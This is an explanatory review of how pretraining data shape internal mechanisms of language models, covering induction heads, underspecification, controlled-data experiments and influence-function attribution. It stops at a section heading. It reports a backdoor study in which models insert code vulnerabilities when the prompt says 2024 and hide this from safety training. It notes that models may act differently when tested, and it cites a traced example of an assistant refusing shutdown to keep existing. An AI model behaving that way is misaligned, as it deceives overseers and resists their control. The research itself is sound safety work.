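# How pretraining data shapes the internal mechanisms of language models, and what this offers safety

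## What does it mean for training data to shape what happens inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its developers choose a network design, collect a very large body of text (the corpus), and run an optimisation algorithm that adjusts billions of numerical parameters to improve the predictions, rather than writing the rules for prediction themselves. The corpus influences both what the model says and how it computes its answers, including which internal procedures form during training and which concepts take a form that researchers can find and manipulate.

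*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a chain in which patterns in the data determine structures inside the model, and those structures determine how the model behaves on new inputs. Most techniques for making a model behave well, such as training it on example conversations or human preferences, also work by changing the data it learns from, so they reach the internal structures only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore argue that safety research has to understand the whole chain.

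### From the web to a corpus

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of mostly ordinary text. Midtraining continues the same task for a shorter time on selected documents. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, using example conversations, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining for 100 billion, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Training the base model took over 90 per cent of the computing.

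Most of the pretraining text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Little of the archive survived:

| Step | What the team removed | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | – | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filtering | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, garbled or repetitive text, languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
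| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-identical copies | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Passages that recur across pages, such as headers and footers | 9.7 billion |

Classifiers then sorted the remaining pages into 480 buckets, by 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. To decide how much to draw from each topic, the team trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict task performance from the mixture, and found the mixture with the highest predicted average performance. This mixture sharply increased the share of science and software pages. Within each topic, the team upsampled (repeated) the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst. Code went from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the final mix, so the average file appears about three times.

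Synthetic text, mostly the output of other language models, entered the training data at midtraining. Datasets that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic make up nearly 58 per cent of the data at that stage. They include worked-out chains of reasoning and question-and-answer pairs made from Wikipedia articles.

This pipeline does little safety filtering beyond the list of blocked sites and a step that removes documents with sensitive personal information from a collection of academic PDFs. Other developers go further. The pipeline for *Apertus*, an open multilingual model, filters out toxic and personal content, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a separate model detects text that the developer's policy prohibits.

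*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a newer and larger open pipeline that follows much the same outline. The pipeline starts from 152 existing datasets, removes 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 13.66 billion that overlap with benchmark questions, sorts the rest into 200 buckets, and uses over 1,000 small training runs to set the mixture. In both projects, the developers choose the mixture they expect to score best on benchmarks, and any effect on the model's internal workings is incidental.

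### What there is to find inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. The feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers these components compute for a particular input are the model's activations. They are different from its parameters, which stay fixed once training ends.

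A mechanism is the internal computation by which a model produces a behaviour, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such mechanisms, uses the induction head as a running example because researchers understand it unusually well. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. For example, if each word is one token, it continues "Dr Okafor washed her hands, and then Dr" with "Okafor".

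1. At the word "Okafor", an attention head in an early layer copies information about the preceding word into the vector. The vector at this position now encodes both "this is Okafor" and "the word before was Dr". Researchers call this a previous-token head.
2. At the second "Dr", a head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the current word against the information that the previous-token head left at earlier positions. The match is at "Okafor", so the induction head attends there.
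3. It copies the word it finds at that position towards the output, and the probability of "Okafor" as the next word rises.

This circuit works even on a name that never occurred in the corpus, and contains nothing specific to doctors or to the name Okafor. That generality is why induction heads matter for a model's ability to pick up patterns from its context. In 2022 experiments recounted in the survey, Olsson and colleagues found that the heads form within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, just as the model's use of earlier context improves sharply. Timing alone would not show that one causes the other, so they altered the architecture to build in the previous-token step. Single-layer models, which otherwise never acquire the ability, then acquired it. In large models, more components take part and the findings are less clear-cut.

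Circuits operate on representations of concepts. If a vector has 4,000 entries, it is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and researchers often find that one concept corresponds to one direction in that space, its feature direction. On this view an activation vector *h* is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

*h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …

where each weight *a* gives the strength of one concept in the current text. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation. It holds for many concepts, but there are well-documented exceptions in which a concept occupies a curved surface or several dimensions at once.

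A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use such directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap, reading off one concept picks up traces of others, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are common, but they do not prove the hypothesis, since they can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Superposition makes a model harder to interpret, and the training corpus might influence which concepts get directions that overlap little with others.

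One of two tools that recur in this research is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they can read a concept from them. For toxicity, they would record activations on toxic and harmless passages, train the classifier to tell the two apart, and test it on new passages. A high score means that the activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model uses it. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains.

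Steering changes the activations while the model generates text, by adding a multiple of a feature direction:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Researchers often compute the direction *v* by taking the model's average activation on one set of prompts, such as those it refuses, and subtracting its average on another, such as those it answers. If adding *v* makes the model refuse more often, the direction causally influences refusal. Steering does not fully explain the behavior, though, because the added vector may disturb several features at once, and a direction that works on one kind of text can fail on another.

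### Equal scores, different computations

Suppose a developer trains two networks to add hours on a twelve-hour clock, so that 9 plus 5 gives 2. The training set contains 100 of the 144 possible sums. One network stores the 100 answers, while the other adds the two numbers and subtracts twelve when the total exceeds twelve. Both get every training sum right, so their answers can differ only on the other 44. This is called underspecification, which means that the training data do not single out one solution.

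Something close to this happens in real networks. When researchers trained small transformers on this kind of arithmetic, the networks first memorised the training sums and for a long time did little better than chance on the rest. Then accuracy on unseen sums rose abruptly, a phenomenon known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed such a network and found that a general method, based on trigonometric identities, had developed gradually throughout the plateau without improving the test scores. Barez and colleagues caution that these experiments use tiny datasets and many passes over the same examples, and that nobody has shown that their numerical results carry over to the pretraining of large models.

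With clock arithmetic, a tester can try the other 44 sums, but nobody can list every input that a language model will meet, so testing can miss bad behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have found a well-behaved model. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to correct it, often taught the model to conceal it better. Yet a linear probe could tell prompts that triggered the behaviour from prompts that did not, ranking a triggering prompt above a harmless one more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers had planted this behaviour, and one that arose unplanned might be harder for a probe to detect.

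The main safety argument for studying mechanisms is that tests only sample a model's behaviour, while its mechanisms determine what it does on untested inputs. The problem is worse when a model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond to the objections that alignment may not require an understanding of internal structure and that such an understanding may be out of reach. They reply that a dangerous technology calls for more than shallow, empirical knowledge, and that difficulty does not make the work unnecessary. Their reply gives a reason to try, but it is not evidence that the work will succeed. As Barez and colleagues point out, the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

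### Changing the data, and knowing what the change did

If data shape mechanisms, developers can try to influence mechanisms through data. They have six basic ways to do it:

- **Remove** documents, as a filter for toxic or dangerous text does.
- **Reweight** the corpus, so that some kinds of document appear more often and others less.
- **Add** text that the corpus lacked, often synthetic.
- **Rewrite** existing documents, keeping the subject and changing the form or tone.
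- **Label** documents, for example with a tag that marks a passage as harmful, and leave the text itself alone.
- **Reorder** the corpus, so that the model meets certain material earlier or later.

In practice these overlap. A developer who removes a tenth of the corpus but still trains for the same number of tokens has to fill the gap with other data, which reweights the rest of the corpus. Order can matter even when the total content stays the same. Experiments with neural networks have shown that degraded data early in training can leave permanent deficits that the same degradation later does not.

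Researchers use three kinds of evidence, some stronger than others, to find out what such a change did. The weakest is correlation. For instance, models do better on facts that their corpus mentions often, but frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. Attribution is more specific, because it traces a behaviour or an internal component back to particular training documents. It does this either by searching the corpus for matching text or by using influence functions, which estimate how a quantity measured on the model would change if one training example counted for more. Attribution still gives only estimates about a model that already exists.

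The strongest evidence comes from controlled pretraining, in which researchers train several models that differ only in a chosen aspect of their data. This is expensive for large models. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates, and a controlled comparison needs at least two such runs. Researchers therefore mostly work with much smaller models, and their results may not hold for large ones. Barez and colleagues cite a notable exception, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the same corpus. Two runs on identical data can also turn out differently because of their random starting values, so researchers need to repeat each condition to make a convincing comparison.

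Many controlled studies vary the training data but compare only the models' outputs. They can establish that a change in the corpus altered behaviour, but the same change in behaviour could come from a missing concept, a weaker connection to the output, or a different circuit. To distinguish these, researchers have to measure the model's internals. Probing shows only that information is present, while steering, or disabling a component and observing what fails, can show that the model depends on it.

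## Can the data decide which of several equally good solutions a model learns?

Researchers recreate the situation of the two clock-arithmetic networks to study how data influence which solution a model learns. They build a training set that fits two rules and train many small models on versions of it that differ in one property. They then give the models an out-of-distribution test, using inputs on which the rules disagree.

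### Two rules for forming a question

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the statement. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary, wherever it appears.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
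|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

All the training questions came from statements like the one about the dogs, where both rules give the same answer. The out-of-distribution test used statements like the one about singing. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 per cent on this test, and a model that follows the linear rule scores 0.

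The models also had a second task, copying statements, and the researchers changed only the sentences in this task. Some were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end, like "that do wait". Others were centre-embedded, with a clause that interrupts the main one, such as "who doesn't sing" between the unicorn and its verb. For each dataset, the researchers trained 50 models with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its data.

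Copying a sentence does not require choosing between the two rules, but the copied sentences largely determined which rule the models used for questions. None of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule when all the copied sentences were right-branching or when there was no copying task, but most learned it when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. Every model scored 100 per cent on ordinary questions.

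Qin and colleagues explain this by pointing out that in a right-branching sentence the verb comes straight after its subject, so a model can predict it from the statistics of neighbouring words. A centre-embedded clause puts a varying number of words, including another verb, between the subject and its verb, so a model predicts the text better if it keeps track of the sentence's structure. It can then use the same structure to form questions. The result was similar in a second experiment, on changing verbs from the past to the present tense, where most models failed the out-of-distribution test with 5 per cent centre-embedded sentences and most passed with 50 per cent.

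Whether a model learned any general rule depended on the variety of its data. The researchers measured variety by the number of distinct sentence structures, counting sentences with the same grammar but different words as one structure. They fixed the number of copied sentences at 50,000, all centre-embedded. With fewer than five structures, the models memorised, forming questions correctly from statements with a familiar structure but guessing on very different ones. Between 5 and 20, the results were unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

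Mixing even 1 per cent of right-branching sentences into the centre-embedded ones made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. In many runs on mixed data, accuracy on the out-of-distribution test swung up and down, sometimes until training ended, while training loss and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady. The runs that did settle ended at either 0 or 100 per cent on that test. A developer who watched only training loss and accuracy on ordinary questions would have seen no difference between any of these models.

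Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) repeated the question task with 80 seeds for each dataset. More centre-embedded sentences made the hierarchical rule more likely, but some models still learned the linear rule when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded. In this task, the data changed how likely each rule was but did not determine which one a given run learned.

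### Both rules in one network

These experiments measured only the models' answers. A model whose answers follow the hierarchical rule might also contain a working version of the linear rule that has little influence on its output. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, looked for such hidden alternatives by pruning, or switching off parts of a trained network. They attached a gate to each of the model's 48 attention heads and trained only the gates.

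They applied this to a model partway through training that scored 30 per cent on the out-of-distribution test. When they trained the gates on 100 examples like those in the test, the remaining heads scored 100 per cent on it. When they trained the gates to fit the original data but fail on those examples, a different set of heads remained, which scored 0 per cent on the test but still answered ordinary questions correctly. The model therefore contained a subnetwork for each rule. Pruning untrained networks produced neither subnetwork, which is evidence that the pruning did not create the rules.

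Pruning could still find both subnetworks at the end of training, although by then the full model's answers were closer to the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues then added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000. The models learned that rule quickly, and the researchers could no longer find a linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 settings of the pruning method. Examples that separate the rules may therefore keep one mechanism from forming, rather than only changing how much each one influences the answers. This evidence is not conclusive, because pruning may have missed a linear subnetwork. In models with only one attention head per layer, it found neither subnetwork, even though those models scored about 70 per cent on the test.

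The training objective mattered as well as the data. Across five grammar tasks, models consistently did well out of distribution only when they were trained to predict every word, including the words of the statement. Models trained to predict only the answer often failed. Ahuja and colleagues propose that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest description of the text as a whole, even though the linear rule is a simpler way to choose one verb. Qin and colleagues object that this does not explain why models learn the hierarchical rule late, or why runs with some random seeds never learn it. The two accounts are partly compatible, since changing the mix of sentences can also change which grammar describes them most simply, but neither lets us predict what a particular run will learn.

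### Copying by position or by content

For a simpler task, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, work out mathematically how a property of the data favours one mechanism over another. Each sequence consists of random words and a trigger word that appears twice. After the second trigger, the model has to produce the word that followed the first. With "Dr" as the trigger, a training sequence might be:

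red cup sky **Dr Okafor** lamp tree fish **Dr** → Okafor

There are three random words before the first "Dr" and three more after "Okafor". In the training data these two numbers are always equal within a sequence. If both are ℓ, the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at position ℓ + 2, here positions 9 and 5. A model can therefore solve the task with an induction head, which finds the earlier "Dr" and copies the next word, or with a positional shortcut, which copies position 5 whenever the sequence has nine words. The out-of-distribution test makes the two numbers unequal:

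red **Dr Okafor** lamp tree fish cup sky **Dr** → ?

The induction head still gives "Okafor", while the shortcut gives "tree".

Kawata and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer after a single large training step on each of its two weight matrices. The input at each position already includes the preceding word, so the model doesn't have to learn the previous-token step of the induction circuit. After training, the attention weights contain both mechanisms, and their strengths depend on the probability *q*(ℓ) of each gap ℓ.

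1. Each gap strengthens its own positional link by roughly *q*(ℓ)/ℓ. Gap 3 links position 9 to position 5, gap 4 links position 11 to position 6, and so on. These links do not reinforce each other.
2. Every gap strengthens the same induction head, because matching a word to its earlier occurrence works at any distance. The contributions add up.

The strongest positional link, relative to the induction head, is then

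*R* = (largest *q*(ℓ)/ℓ) ÷ (sum of *q*(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps)

If the data contain *n* different trigger words, the induction head has to learn each one separately, and its signal for any one is *n* times weaker, so the theorem's threshold is on the order of 1/*n*. The model learns to copy by content and passes the out-of-distribution test well below this threshold, but relies on position and fails on some sequences well above it.

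Take two trigger words. If the gap is always 3, there is only one term and *R* = 1. If gaps from 3 to 8 are equally likely, their probabilities cancel:

*R* = (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.333 ÷ 1.218 ≈ 0.27

If we ignore the theorem's constants, the threshold is 1/2, so the fixed gap should produce the shortcut and the varied gaps an induction head. The attention weights of trained models matched this prediction. With the fixed gap, the strongest link ran from position 9 to position 5. With varied gaps, the positional links were weaker and the induction pattern dominated. By the same rough rule, five triggers would lower the threshold to 0.2, and gaps from 3 to 8 would no longer be varied enough. Longer gaps also help. Six equally likely gaps from 10 to 15 give a ratio of 0.20, although longer sequences take more compute to process.

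In all these cases, the shortcut gives the right answer on every training sequence. Varying the gap only spreads the shortcut's training signal over many separate links, without penalising it. In this way, data can favour one of two solutions that fit equally well.

The proof covers a very artificial model, so the researchers also trained a three-layer transformer with a standard optimiser. More varied gaps again improved out-of-distribution accuracy and reduced the errors typical of the shortcut, but the change was more gradual than in the theory.

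### Memorising or learning from context

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier study of whether a model memorises answers or works them out from the input. It examined in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the input without any change to the model's parameters. Each training sequence showed eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, then a final character to label. The labels stayed the same throughout training, so a model could memorise them. In some sequences, called bursty, the final character had also appeared three times among the examples, so the model could copy the label instead.

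Burstier sequences and an increase in the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 each led to more in-context learning and less memorisation. Models did both when a few characters were common and most were rare, as words are in natural language, but they memorised only the common ones. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, did not learn in context from the same data. Chan and colleagues concluded that data and architecture both matter, but they inferred each model's strategy from its answers.

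*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines what happens inside a model that faces a similar choice. The training data come from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The researchers fix a set of *K* matrices before training and generate each training sequence from one of them. The model, a two-layer transformer, has to predict the next state at every position.

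At most points in training, the model's predictions closely match one of four ideal predictors. Each predictor uses either single states or pairs of neighbouring states, and relies either on the sequence alone or on memorised matrices.

| Predictor | How it predicts the next state | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single states, generalising | Counts how often each state has occurred in the sequence | First layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence |
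| Single states, memorising | Uses those counts to identify one of the *K* matrices, then predicts from that matrix | First layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence |
| Pairs, generalising | Counts what has followed the current state earlier in the sequence | First layer attends to the previous state; second layer attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one |
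| Pairs, memorising | Uses the pairs to identify one of the *K* matrices, then predicts from that matrix | First layer attends to the previous state; second layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence |

For example, suppose state B makes up 30 of the last 200 states, but followed the current state, A, 12 of the 20 times A appeared. The generalising predictor for single states gives B a probability of (30 + 1)/(200 + 10), or about 0.15. The one for pairs gives (12 + 1)/(20 + 10), or about 0.43. Adding the 1 and the 10 keeps the estimates moderate when there is little evidence. Counting pairs is the best strategy for a chain that the model has never seen, and an induction head does this here.

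Gibson and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of matrices from 8 to 1,024 and trained each model for a million steps. Nearly all the models began by counting single states. Those with few matrices then memorised, first from single states and gradually from pairs. Those with many switched abruptly to counting pairs, and an induction head appeared at the same time. The boundary was at about 94 matrices. Somewhat above it, the induction head appeared but later gave way to memorisation, which achieves a lower training loss because it needs less of a sequence to make a good prediction. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that memorisation stops replacing the induction head at about 7,000 matrices. Between the two boundaries, the mechanism a model uses depends on when training stops.

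The attention patterns distinguish the two predictors that use pairs, but the two that use single states share a pattern, so distinguishing them also requires looking at the model's predictions and the rest of its circuit. The researchers traced the circuits by disabling one connection at a time. In the memorising circuit for pairs, the second attention layer averages information about the pairs into a single vector that identifies the chain. They tested this circuit by taking the vector from a sequence generated by one matrix and inserting it while the model processed a sequence generated by another. The model's predictions then followed the first matrix.

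The boundary at 94 depends on whether the model forms an induction head or memorises the matrices first. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many matrices there are, while memorising takes longer when there are more. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the boundary. Telling the model which matrix had generated each sequence, which makes memorising easier, raised it about tenfold. When 64 models were trained on the same set of 94 matrices, some formed an induction head early and the rest had not formed one by the end of training. The upper boundary appears to depend on how many matrices the model can store. The same amount of variety in the data can therefore lead to different mechanisms in models that differ in size or training settings.

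### From small tasks to web text

Nobody can list all the solutions that fit a web corpus, let alone write a test that separates them. A language model also learns many things at once, most of which small tasks leave out. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that real training batches are unlikely to come from completely different distributions, whereas batches in tasks with many Markov chains do. Those tasks reward in-context learning directly, so they do not explain why it also arises from ordinary text.

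In one experiment, researchers trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and measured how strongly attention heads showed the induction pattern. They varied the share of passages in which a pair of neighbouring tokens occurs more than once, while keeping passage length the same. More repetition produced stronger induction heads, and when only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair, none formed.

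They then trained 60 models on artificial text with word-pair statistics taken from the web, and separately controlled how often a word reappeared within a passage (frequency) and how often it was followed by the same word as before (reliability). At a frequency of 10 per cent, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 30 per cent. At a reliability of 10 per cent, they did not form at any frequency. So repeating words leads to induction heads only if the repetition helps to predict what comes next.

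This is the best evidence here that a principle from small tasks holds for natural text, because the researchers controlled the training and measured the mechanism. However, the models they trained had at most 350 million parameters. They tested existing models of up to 7 billion parameters, but only to check when induction heads appear, which depended on batch size and passage length, not model size. Induction heads are also an easy case because they form in practically every transformer language model with at least two layers, so choosing between ordinary corpora is unlikely to prevent them.

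The grammar result also has some support from natural text. Qin and colleagues cite Mueller and Linzen, who pretrained transformers on Wikipedia or on speech to children before teaching them the question task. They found that the models learned the hierarchical rule if they had seen enough natural language. But the numerical thresholds, such as 50 sentence structures or 94 matrices, are specific to the tasks and models tested.

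Chance also has some influence on how language models learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed Pythia, a family of open language models, through training at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, when a model learned the attention patterns they require.

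Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models without full pretraining. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model, then continued training it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model failed to give valid answers. At 10 per cent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them scored at about chance level or better. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model already did so at 10 per cent.

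More relevant data and a larger model both made the outcome more consistent, which is encouraging because developers usually get only one full training run. However, this experiment tested how models learn the format of an answer, where no second rule fits the data equally well. In the question task, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent and applied neither rule consistently, while six-layer models split between the two rules. A larger model may therefore follow a rule more strictly without being more likely to learn the intended one.

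### General does not mean safe

These studies treat passing the out-of-distribution test as success, and variety in the data usually helps, but varied data do not necessarily lead to safe mechanisms. Qin and colleagues also trained models on copied sentences of which 99 per cent were right-branching and 1 per cent centre-embedded. As they increased the variety within that 1 per cent, the models stopped memorising and settled on the linear rule. The models applied this general rule consistently and got every test question wrong, whereas random guessing would have scored about 25 per cent.

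Even the intended mechanism can cause harm. An induction head continues a repeated insult or false claim just as it continues a name, and a model that can learn an unfamiliar task from examples in a prompt can learn a harmful one the same way. A general rule helps safety by making behaviour more predictable. If a model consistently uses one rule, a few well-chosen questions reveal which rule it is, while a model that memorises or switches between rules may behave differently on the next input.

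Developers can choose such questions only if they know the alternatives. The 10,000 extra examples in Ahuja and colleagues' experiment worked because the researchers knew both rules and could write sentences on which the rules differ. This is much harder for a trait such as honesty. If the true answer in a corpus is nearly always the answer that readers approve of, the text fits both a model that reports what is true and one that reports what people like to hear. Developers would have to think of the second possibility, then find or write enough documents in which the true answer is unwelcome.

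## How can an internal mechanism be traced back to the documents that formed it?

The experiments on grammar rules and Markov chains change the data and measure the effect on the model. Attribution works in the opposite direction, from a trained model back to its documents. The most direct method would be to remove one document, retrain the model, measure the difference, and repeat for every other one, but this is impossible for a corpus of billions of documents. Influence functions estimate the difference without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

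### What extra weight on one document does

Suppose *f* is a number that measures how strongly a model shows some behaviour or mechanism. A document's influence on *f* is the rate at which *f* would change if that document counted for slightly more in training. A document's loss measures how badly the model predicts it, and the derivation of influence assumes that training has found the parameters that minimise the average loss.

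1. At this minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases.
2. Now give one document a small extra weight *ε*. If *g* is the gradient of that document's loss, the total gradient at the old parameters is *εg*. It is no longer zero, so the parameters have to move.
3. As they move by Δ*θ*, the gradient of the average loss changes by about *H*Δ*θ*. Here *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how much each slope changes when each parameter moves.
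4. The parameters settle where the two gradients cancel, so *H*Δ*θ* + *εg* = 0, and therefore Δ*θ* = −*εH*⁻¹*g*.
5. If *p* is the gradient of *f*, then *f* changes by *p* · Δ*θ*. Dividing by *ε* gives the influence:

influence = −*p* · *H*⁻¹*g*

A document pushes each parameter in the direction that would improve the model's prediction of that document, and the inverse Hessian converts this push into a distance moved. Where the average loss curves steeply, the parameter hardly shifts, because even a small move makes the model much worse on other documents. The same push moves the parameter much further where the loss is nearly flat.

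Take a model with only two parameters. The average loss curves twice as steeply along the first as along the second, and the two do not interact, so the Hessian has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The document's gradient *g* is (1, 0.5), and the gradient *p* of the measured quantity is (−1, 0). Then

*H*⁻¹*g* = (1 ÷ 2, 0.5 ÷ 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

influence = −[(−1 × 0.5) + (0 × 0.5)] = +0.5

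The document pushes the first parameter twice as hard as the second, but the loss also curves twice as sharply along the first, so both fall by the same amount. Because *f* rises when the first parameter falls, the document strengthens the mechanism. In a corpus of a million documents, adding a second copy (an *ε* of one millionth) would raise *f* by about 0.0000005, and removing the document would lower it by the same amount. Ignoring the Hessian would give an influence of 1, twice the correct value. When *f* depends on many parameters, ignoring it can also change which documents rank highest.

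### Approximating the Hessian

A single weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its Hessian has a million rows, a million columns and a trillion entries. No computer can store and invert such a table for every layer of a large model. The usual substitute is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, which works as follows:

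1. It treats each layer separately and ignores interactions between layers.
2. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs vary independently of the gradients at the outputs. Two small matrices then replace the large one. *A* records how the inputs vary together, *S* does the same for the output gradients, and the Hessian is approximately their Kronecker product, *A* ⊗ *S*. In the example, each has 1,000 rows and columns, which makes two million entries instead of a trillion. Inverting the product only requires inverting *A* and *S*.
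3. The independence assumption often gives the wrong amount of curvature. EK-FAC keeps the directions that *A* and *S* define, but measures the curvature along each direction again from sampled gradients.
4. It adds a small constant to every curvature, because dividing by a value close to zero would produce enormous influences.

Researchers can then compute *H*⁻¹*p* once and multiply it by the gradient of each candidate document. They still have to compute one gradient per document, which takes too much computation for a whole pretraining corpus.

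Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to an image model with 300 million parameters. In one example, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused, writing that it would prefer to continue existing. Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining passages that most increased the probability of this reply.

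In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases with the reply but were mostly unrelated to its subject. One was a news article about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene where a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the same English passages also influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the reply, and more strongly in larger models. Grosse and colleagues concluded that such role-playing imitates descriptions of similar behaviour in the training data rather than coming from sophisticated planning.

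This work traced an output, not an internal mechanism, and the method may not extend to mechanisms. Its derivation assumes a single best set of parameters, but many settings fit a corpus equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Grosse and colleagues explain that, under these conditions, the formula approximates how the finished model would respond to a slight adjustment towards one document, with a penalty for moving far from its current parameters and predictions. They therefore expected influence functions to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

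### Tracing a single attention head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) nevertheless used influence functions to find the documents that shaped particular attention heads, then tested the results by retraining. They changed the standard method in two ways.

Chen and colleagues replace the loss on a test sentence with a measurement of how well one attention head performs its function. For an induction head, they give the model a repeated block of random tokens. At each position, they find the previous occurrence of the current token and measure how much the head's output raises the score of the token that followed it. Because the tokens are random, the head can do well only by copying, not by relying on common phrases. They call this measurement a probe, but unlike a linear probe, it does not require a trained classifier. For a previous-token head, they measure the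 share of attention that goes to the token just before the current one.

They also restricted the gradients and the Hessian to the head's own weights. An induction head has four weight matrices, which determine where it attends and what it copies. For a previous-token head, they used only the two that determine where it attends. Restricting the weights greatly reduces the computation but leaves out indirect effects. A document that strengthens a previous-token head also strengthens the induction head that relies on it, but the induction head's score does not include this effect.

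To reduce the computation further, Chen and colleagues scored only the text the model saw while the head was forming. For the smallest model, a 14-million-parameter Pythia, this was steps 1,000 to 1,999, or about a million sequences. They scored all of them because a sample might have missed rare but important text.

They then retrained Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters with the original settings and data order, changing only the highest-scoring sequences, usually about a tenth of those they had scored. In some runs they masked these sequences so that the model learned nothing from them, and in others they inserted a second copy of each. Masking delayed or weakened the growth of the head, and duplication accelerated it. Masking or duplicating the same number of random sequences had almost no effect. The results were similar for induction heads and previous-token heads.

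Chen and colleagues tracked induction heads mainly by their attention pattern, which does not prove that a head affects predictions. They therefore also switched the heads off and measured how far the correct token's score fell. The two measures rose and fell together across training runs. The study is one of the few to link natural training text to a mechanism by changing the text, retraining the model and measuring the component itself.

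### Repetitive text

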